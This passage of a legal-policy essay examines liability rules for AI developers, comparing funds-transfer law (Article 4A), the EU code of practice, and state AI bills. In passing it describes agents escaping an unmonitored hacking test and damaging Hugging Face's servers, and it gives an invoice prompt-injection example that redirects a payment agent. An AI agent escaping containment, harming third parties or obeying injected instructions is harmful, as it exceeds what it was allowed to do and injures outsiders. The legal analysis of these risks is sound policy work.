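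| Date | Event | Version the developer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2026 | Authors publish the new version | Old or new |
| March, June and September 2027 | Developer releases three stronger models | Old or new |
| December 5, 2027 | Grace period ends; fourth model | New |
| December 2029 | Authors publish the next revision; twelfth model | New or its successor |
| December 2030 | Second grace period ends; sixteenth model | Successor only |

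Suppose the new version requires developers to monitor agents during hacking tests, and the old one did not. In October 2027 an unmonitored agent escapes and damages a stranger's servers. The developer keeps its defense, although the new version came out ten months earlier. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim could show the jury the new version as evidence that a careful developer would have monitored the test.

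A grace period is still sensible, because a company can't install new controls on the day somebody recommends them. It is also not the main source of delay. The oldest text on which a developer can rely reaches an age of

drafting time + time between revisions + grace period,

or 6 + 36 + 12 = 54 months in this example. Cutting the grace period to three months reduces the total to 45 months. Revising the framework every year and keeping the full grace period reduces it to 30. A legislature that wants a current standard should therefore worry more about how often the authors revise it. It could also give companies less time for cheap measures, such as switching on a monitor they already own, than for new buildings or hardware.

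### Certificates that expire

An expiry date on a certificate forces a new inspection even if nobody has revised the standard. But a model's risk depends more on what the developer does to it than on how much time has passed. Suppose a verifier certifies a model for a year in January, and in March the developer lets it browse the web and make payments. The certificate is valid for another ten months, even though nobody has checked the system customers are now using.

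Ohio's HB 628 deals with part of this problem, because a developer can lose its protection if it fails to tell the verifier about an important change and that failure causes the injury. A stricter rule would suspend the certificate until the verifier had checked the change.

Frequent checks take time that verifiers may not have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most tests of serious risks. For a developer that releases a new model every three months, that is about a third of the time between releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed mandate for government tests would constrain developers only to the extent that the US testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can keep up with releases. It adds that with only about five leading developers,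 government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

### The EU's "state of the art"

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must often meet at least the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", the methods developers themselves accept as the best available. Judge Hand drew a similar line in *Hooper* between what tug companies did and what they should have done.

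The code also requires a developer to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. An accident or near miss involving another company's similar model can be such a reason. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer running similar hacking tests would therefore have had reason to review its own isolation measures at once. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or they will release a stronger model within a month. A new tool, further training or more computing power at the time of use can require an earlier update.

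Unusually, the code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. A developer that had forecast a dangerous level of hacking ability could hardly argue later that it was unforeseeable.

Some parts of the European rules could still become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote that this threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and could cover hundreds within a few years. Illinois's SB 3444 also uses a fixed number. The code relaxes one duty automatically as downloadable models improve, since a developer need not secure a model weaker than one anyone can download. The experts wanted the EU to update the code on a regular schedule,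 such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.

The larger difficulty is deciding what the state of the art is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code explains how to choose between competing claims. It proposes that a method should qualify if developers can feasibly adopt it, if its burden is proportionate to its effect, and if outsiders can check that it works. The proportionality test resembles the Hand formula. The paper also recommends that the EU's AI Office keep a register of qualifying methods.

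A register would specify what developers should do, which "state of the art" alone does not. Without one, a court would face the same problem as in *LabMD*. But a register has to be updated, and if the AI Office took three years to add a new method, the register would be as slow as the framework in the timeline. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from interface, describes this as a classic regulatory problem, in which specific rules become obsolete and vague ones leave companies uncertain.

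### What a standard could point to now

US courts don't have to follow the EU code, though CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the code may shape expectations outside the EU. A US standard could also refer to companies' own safety frameworks, security levels written by outside experts, or tests of whether safeguards work.

In safety frameworks, developers describe which capabilities would be dangerous and how they would respond. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks commonly include regular tests, conditions for halting a release or further development, and some form of oversight. Companies revise them faster than regulators revise guidance. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and the second version in April 2025.

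A company can also weaken its own framework, which would make any legal protection based on it easier to qualify for. The EU code limits this by requiring companies to keep their frameworks at least state of the art and to record what they changed and why.

The frameworks also differ in what they cover. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, which compared eight companies, listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that Anthropic's policy at the time did not address harmful manipulation and Meta's did not address loss of control. But Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found that most of the measures it examined in the code had support in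 at least five companies' documents.

Developers' written policies therefore agree on many precautions, but they are weak evidence of custom because a court would want to know what companies actually do. OpenAI, for example, monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the hacking tests that went wrong. Choi's customary-care standard might work for testing a model before release, where written policies largely agree, but it would give little guidance on isolating agents during a test. Where practices differ, a victim can cite the most careful company's practice as evidence that a precaution was feasible, as Hand did with the tug line that supplied radios.

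The most detailed standard for protecting model weights from theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND that defines five security levels. Each level describes what a company needs to withstand a particular class of attacker, up to the best-funded state operations. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. A court could ask which attackers a developer should have expected and whether its security met the corresponding level. The levels do not cover misuse by paying customers.

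Defining a security standard by the attackers it must stop helps it last, because "secure against criminal gangs" keeps its meaning as the gangs improve. However, the measures needed to meet the standard change. RAND's estimates describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. If AI lets a small gang do what once took a government, the list of measures for the middle security levels will be too short.

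AI companies cannot yet meet level 5, the top security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, estimates that leading AI companies are at about level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* doubts that companies will reach level 5 before AI can automate AI research.

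*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), published in March, is a first draft of requirements for security level 5. The requirements are designed for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data could leave it. The draft concentrates on facilities and hardware that take years to prepare, with the aim of making this possible by 2028 or 2029.

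These long lead times create a problem for negligence law. If a state stole a model in 2028, the developer could truthfully say that no amount of spending that year would have prevented it. The careless decision might have been to order ordinary chips and buildings in 2026. A court should therefore ask when the developer had to start preparing, as well as what it could have done on the day of the theft. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. They may not endorse all of it, but their companies would have trouble claiming they did not know about the lead times.

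Safeguard tests measure results instead of paperwork. The EU code generally requires testing by both the developer and outside evaluators, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. If evaluators use the newest attacks each time, the standard rises without anyone rewriting it. A pass applies only to the version tested. The code also lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if an early search finds none who are qualified, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

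### Judging old decisions

Fathom argued in October 2025 that negligence law is a poor fit for AI because judges and jurors who are not experts set the standard, and only after someone has been hurt. It imagined a juror deciding whether an AI company had chosen sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorderly. Fathom also thought companies would learn little from the verdict, since the technology would have changed by then.

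Courts judge care by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The First Circuit applied that standard in *Patco* and did not need the regulators' 2011 supplement to find fault with the bank.

Jurors may find it harder than the rule assumes to judge a precaution without hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. A majority of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. An instruction meant to reduce the effect of hindsight made no significant difference.

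Better records would help juries more than better instructions. The EU code requires developers to record their key safety decisions and why they chose one method over another, so a jury could read what staff wrote before an accident.

Fathom's point that companies learn little from verdicts is stronger for rulings on technical measures than for rulings on conduct. The *Patco* court's criticism of challenge questions soon mattered less because regulators had already rejected them as a primary control. Its criticism of the bank for ignoring its own risk scores still applies to any company with a monitoring system. Likewise, a 2030 ruling on how OpenAI isolated its agents might be obsolete, but a ruling on whether a developer may resume a test after repeated warnings would not be.

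## Which parts of the funds-transfer rule could carry over to AI

A standard of care matters to a victim only if failing to meet it costs somebody money. The table shows who bears the loss under each of the main rules described so far and what can shift it to someone else.

| Rule | Who bears the loss at the start | What moves it | Who must prove what | Who decides | What the injured person can get |
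|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4A | Bank | An agreed, commercially reasonable procedure that the bank followed in good faith | Bank: good faith and compliance. Customer: that the thief got in through neither its people nor a source it controlled | Judge on reasonableness; judge or jury on the facts | Refund with interest, or nothing |
| Regulation E | Bank | Late reporting by the consumer | Bank: that the consumer authorized the transfer or reported late | Bank first, then a court | All but $50 after a prompt report |
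| Negligence after a data breach | Victim | Carelessness that caused a recognized kind of harm | Victim: everything | Usually a jury | Full compensation, if the claim survives |
| Ohio's data-breach act | Victim | Carelessness, unless the company had a recognized security program | Victim: negligence. Company: its program and its compliance | Judge or jury | Contract claims and claims under other states' laws |
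| Ohio's HB 628, for verified AI | Victim | Listed kinds of misconduct | Victim: misconduct, by clear and convincing evidence | A court, after a private verifier has approved the system | Almost nothing from a candid developer |
| Illinois's SB 3444, for mass harm by AI | Victim | Intent or recklessness | Victim: intent or recklessness | A court, but the developer writes its own safety protocol | Ordinary claims for harm below the bill's thresholds |

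Only the two payments rules place the loss on the firm by default. Under Article 4A, a bank has to qualify for protection from that loss, whereas an AI developer owes nothing unless the victim establishes liability, which the AI bills make harder.

### The clauses of Article 4A

The funds-transfer rule makes the bank bear the loss by default, and AI law has almost no counterpart to this. If a bank pays a forged order that no agreed procedure verified, its only remedy is to try to recover the money from whoever received it, according to the official comments published by the South Carolina Legislature. The New York State Senate's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report With Respect* (2018) also prevents the bank from removing its duty to refund by contract. California's AB 316 stops a developer from using its AI's autonomy as a defense, but the victim must still prove the rest of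 the case. A legislature could instead make the developer bear the loss by default, which would give developers a reason to offer good security procedures.

Developers have contracts with their customers, so the parties could agree on a security procedure. But software contracts mostly deal with risk through disclaimers, and few describe any checks. Musser (2025) writes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that vendors routinely disclaim liability for insecure software and that courts routinely enforce the disclaimers, even in standard forms the customer couldn't negotiate. An AI rule would therefore also need Article 4A's limits on contracts. The agreement would have to describe a real check, and a judge would have to be free to find it inadequate.

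Under Article 4A, whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable depends partly on the customer's usual payment orders. An AI rule could similarly consider how a customer usually uses an agent. An agent that only reads invoices needs fewer checks than one that pays them, and the provider can often tell from its records how a customer uses the agent. However, a bank customer's usual payments are also a rough guide to how much a thief could take. Usual use offers no similar guide when an agent can harm outsiders. A two-person firm could run an agent capable of disabling a hospital's computers, and a procedure scaled to the firm's needs would do little to protect the hospital.

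The refusal rule has the same limit. It is fair because the company that turns down the safer procedure bears the loss. A business could also decline to have an employee approve its agent's payments and accept that risk in writing. But if it declined a safeguard that kept the agent from attacking other companies, it could not accept the risk on their behalf.

The duty to prove good faith and actual compliance would carry over best, because the main reason for it is that the firm has the logs, whether or not it has an agreement with the injured person. Ohio's data-breach act already makes the company prove that it followed its program, while HB 628 would make the victim find out what the developer had told its verifier.

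A developer may run hundreds of checks, though, and it would be harsh to take away its protection over a lapse unrelated to the harm. Article 4A's section on mistaken orders, such as an order for $1 million that should have been for $1,000, offers a model. According to the text in the South Carolina Senate's journal, the sender avoids the loss if it followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors and proves that the bank would have caught the mistake by following it too. For AI, the burden should probably be reversed, so that a developer that skipped a check has to prove that the check would not have helped, since the developer holds the evidence.

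Article 4A also keeps the amount at stake predictable. A forged $100,000 order costs the bank $100,000 plus interest. Under the New York State Senate's *Liability for Late or Improper Execution or Failure to Execute Payment* (2026), a bank that delays or mishandles a genuine transfer generally owes interest and expenses, and it pays for other losses only if it expressly agreed to. The best-known example of such losses is *Evra v. Swiss Bank* (1982), in which a company lost a ship charter worth about $2 million because a bank failed to process a $27,000 payment. According to the comments in the South Carolina Senate's journal, the employees who process wires are the wrong people to weigh that risk against the price, and assessing each order would undermine a fast, cheap service.

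Losses from an agent that only moves money are similarly capped by the account balance or by a limit the customer chooses, but there is no such cap for an agent that can run code on other people's computers.

### A draft rule and a forged instruction

A statute that copied these clauses might provide:

- The company behind an AI system (the provider) pays for losses the system causes when nobody with authority told it to act that way.
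- The injured party bears the loss instead if it and the provider had agreed on a way to check instructions, a judge finds the check reasonable for that party, and the provider proves that it followed the check in good faith.
- The loss returns to the provider if the injured party proves that the forger got in through neither its people nor a source it controlled.
- A customer that refuses a reasonable check in writing must accept the results of the weaker one it chose.
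- The provider owes the money that the system moved, plus interest, and more only if it has agreed to more.

Suppose a flooring wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The wholesaler and the agent's provider have agreed that two employees must approve any payment to a new account. A thief takes over both employees' phones and has the agent send $80,000 abroad. The provider's logs show both approvals, so the wholesaler bears the loss. If the agent had paid after only one approval, the provider would refund the $80,000 with interest.

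The draft rule fits this case well. The wholesaler knew what the security check was, could have asked for a stronger one and controlled the phones. The provider knows which checks it must run and how much it could owe.

The rule fits less well if the thief doesn't need a password. Suppose the thief hides text in an emailed invoice, and the agent reads it as an instruction to change a supplier's account number. Article 4A's drafters assumed that a thief needs confidential information from either the bank's side or the customer's. Here the thief needs none, so the wholesaler could argue that the breach didn't come from its side. The provider would answer that the thief got in through the wholesaler's inbox. The statute would have to settle who bears the loss, and the provider seems the better choice because only it can make the agent harder to fool.

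### Agents and existing payment law

Under current law, the wholesaler could have separate disputes with its bank and with the agent's provider. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the first as largely settled. A user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what that party does with them unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew the user had revoked access.

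An older rule in Article 4A supports the same conclusion. If a customer sends an order through an outside communication system and the system garbles it, the customer must generally honor the garbled version, because the statute makes the system the customer's agent. In an example from the comments in the South Carolina Senate's journal, a clearing house mistakenly changes a bank's $100,000 instruction to $1 million, and the sending bank is responsible for the error. Article 4A does not govern whether the clearing house must reimburse the bank. An AI agent does much more than transmit an order, so a court might not apply this section to it, but ordinary agency law could lead to the same result.

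Consumers may be no better off. Regulation E normally protects a consumer against a thief, but as Goodwin reads it, a transfer counts as authorized if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent then went beyond what she intended. Credit cards leave more room for a dispute, because a cardholder can challenge a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

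The law on disputes between the user and the provider is much less settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching all of a traveler's instructions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and a court would have to decide based on the traveler's words and the records. The draft rule would not help, because it applies when an agent follows forged instructions, and here the agent carried out the traveler's own instructions badly.

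Card networks have begun to require something close to a security procedure. Visa makes providers of agent payments register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. A provider that follows the rules will probably avoid the network's fines, but its customers can still sue. Article 4A's rule would give providers another reason to comply, because a provider that proved it had followed a reasonable version of these checks would not have to cover the loss from a forged instruction.

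According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need to change for AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions one of the biggest issues, Pinsent Masons reports.

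### Stolen weights and escaped agents

Suppose criminals copy a model's weights from a developer's servers, remove its safeguards and use it to write malware that shuts down a chain of dental clinics for a week. The clinics have never dealt with the developer, and nobody offered them a security procedure. A judge therefore has no customer wishes or usual payment orders to consider, and no refusal of a procedure to enforce.

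Applied literally, the draft makes the developer liable however good its security was, because no agreement exists that could shift the loss. But the clinics would win their case and collect nothing, because the last clause limits the payment to money that the system transferred, and it transferred none.

A legislature could rewrite the second clause so that a developer qualifies by meeting a published standard. Most of the AI bills work roughly this way. The clinics would then lose their claim because the developer had followed rules that other people chose. The developer may well have agreed on security terms with its cloud supplier or largest customers, but the clinics were not parties to those agreements.

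Ordinary tort law might not help the clinics much either. Musser describes courts refusing to hold manufacturers liable when terrorists made fertilizer into a bomb and when someone poisoned Tylenol. A developer that lets thieves take its model is perhaps closer to the landlord in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), who stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults and was liable when an intruder attacked a tenant. But that landlord's duty was to tenants, and the clinics have no such relationship with the developer.

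The case for moving the loss to an outside company is weaker still when a developer's own agents damage that company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A bank's customer gets fast, cheap payments in return for the risk, and can compare banks, pay for a stronger security procedure or keep less money in the account. The outside company doesn't know about the test and gets nothing from it.

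Supporters of a safe harbor could reply that Article 4A also limits claims between parties who never made a contract. The bank at fault in *Evra* was an intermediary that the sender had not dealt with, and Studco recovered nothing from the credit union that held the fraudster's account. That is a fair point, but the sender in *Evra* and Studco had both chosen to send money through the banking system. A company that connects a server to the internet has not similarly chosen to take part in other companies' tests.

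### Contract duties and duties to strangers

Musser's article explains why the law separates customers from strangers. Courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. They do this between strangers because they fear unlimited liability, and between parties to a contract because they want the parties to divide the risk themselves.

Professional malpractice is the main exception. Clients usually can't judge a lawyer's work, so tort law gives them a claim for careless work even though they could have bargained over the risk. Musser thinks software users are in a similar position because they rarely see the code, and would give them a similar claim. The claim would extend only to people in "near-privity" with the developer, meaning its customers and perhaps a small, known group that relies on the work. Such a group might be law graduates whose bar exam results depend on software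 that a state agency bought.

Musser sets aside problems specific to AI, but the article's definition of software includes AI. The proposal suits the flooring wholesaler, who has a contract but cannot inspect the agent. It would leave the dental clinics, and any company that agents damage during a test, with no claim for financial loss. Musser accepts that any limit on duty leaves some injured people without a remedy. The reason for a limit is that a flaw in a program exists in every copy, so a single mistake could cost more than the developer is worth or could insure.

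Musser argues that the limit would still deter carelessness. If hackers steal a retailer's customer data through bad software, the retailer's costs are far larger than any one customer's, so a suit by the retailer alone puts pressure on the software maker. This does not work for an internal test, because there is no customer in the middle, and if the outside company can't sue, nobody harmed by the test can. Unlimited liability is also less of a concern when agents break into one company than when a flaw disables millions of computers. Musser's limit is therefore easier to defend for stolen weights than for escaped agents.

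### Repairs for third parties

A legislature that wanted to protect careful developers from third parties' claims would have to give those third parties something in place of the missing agreement, most directly money. It could grant the safe harbor only to developers that paid into a fund, or carried insurance, that compensated third parties whether or not the developer had been careless. A company that lost $8 million to an escaped agent would then collect without having to prove anything about the developer's security.

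The best objection to compulsory insurance is that it could fail in the largest disasters. If criminals used a stolen model against 5,000 companies at once and each lost $1 million, a $50 million policy would cover only 1% of the losses. Insurers rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time, but attacks on software often hit many customers at once. The government could cover the losses that insurers don't, but taxpayers would then pay for developers' carelessness. A fund could spread the cost across the industry, but contributions would have to reflect each developer's risk, which nobody can yet measure well.

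A presumption of reasonable care would harm victims less than immunity would, because they could still make the argument from *Hooper*. The objection is that the developer would gain very little, since victims must already prove carelessness. A presumption would help the developer more if the law first put the burden of proof on it, as Article 4A does with banks. Under that rule, if agents escaped from a test, the court would presume that the developer had been careless. The developer could shift the burden back to the victim by proving that it had followed a sound procedure.

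Developers would then lose some cases in which no one could establish what careful testing required, as Comerica lost to Experi-Metal. That outcome, like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, is easier to accept for internal tests than for a released model that a customer or criminal has misused.

A cap on damages would limit liability to a known amount, as Article 4A does. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019 to plan the country's cyber defenses, proposed limiting software makers' liability to 15 percent of annual revenue. Musser points out that the cap seems to apply to each lawsuit separately. When hackers compromised SolarWinds' software in 2020, 425 of the 500 largest US companies used its product, so damages from those customers' suits alone could have reached almost 64 times SolarWinds' annual revenue. A useful cap would have to limit the total damages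 from an incident.

Even a well-drafted cap leaves victims to bear any losses above it. A bank's refund equals the money the customer lost, but a cap based on the developer's revenue is unrelated to how much a third party lost. Musser adds that if a company can't charge enough to cover the harm its product causes, the product may be doing more harm than good, and a cap hides this.

The evidence on caps on medical malpractice damages is mixed. Among the studies Musser collects, one found that caps made insurance markets more stable, while another found that they reduced patient safety without bringing in more doctors or lowering costs. A third found that caps weakened the incentive to patent new medical devices, which counts against the argument that they encourage innovation.

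The last repair would exclude catastrophic harm from the safe harbor, the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444. Developers would keep their protection for ordinary accidents but lose it if, for example, damage exceeded $1 billion. Like SB 3444, the rule would treat victims on either side of its threshold very differently, but here the victims just below it would get nothing. In the very largest disasters, victims would regain the right to sue, but the company couldn't pay the damages.

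Lawmakers could avoid the threshold by excluding dangerous activities instead of large losses. For example, the safe harbor might not apply to tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. A developer would know before starting such a test that it had no protection. However, someone would have to update the list of excluded activities as models gained new abilities.
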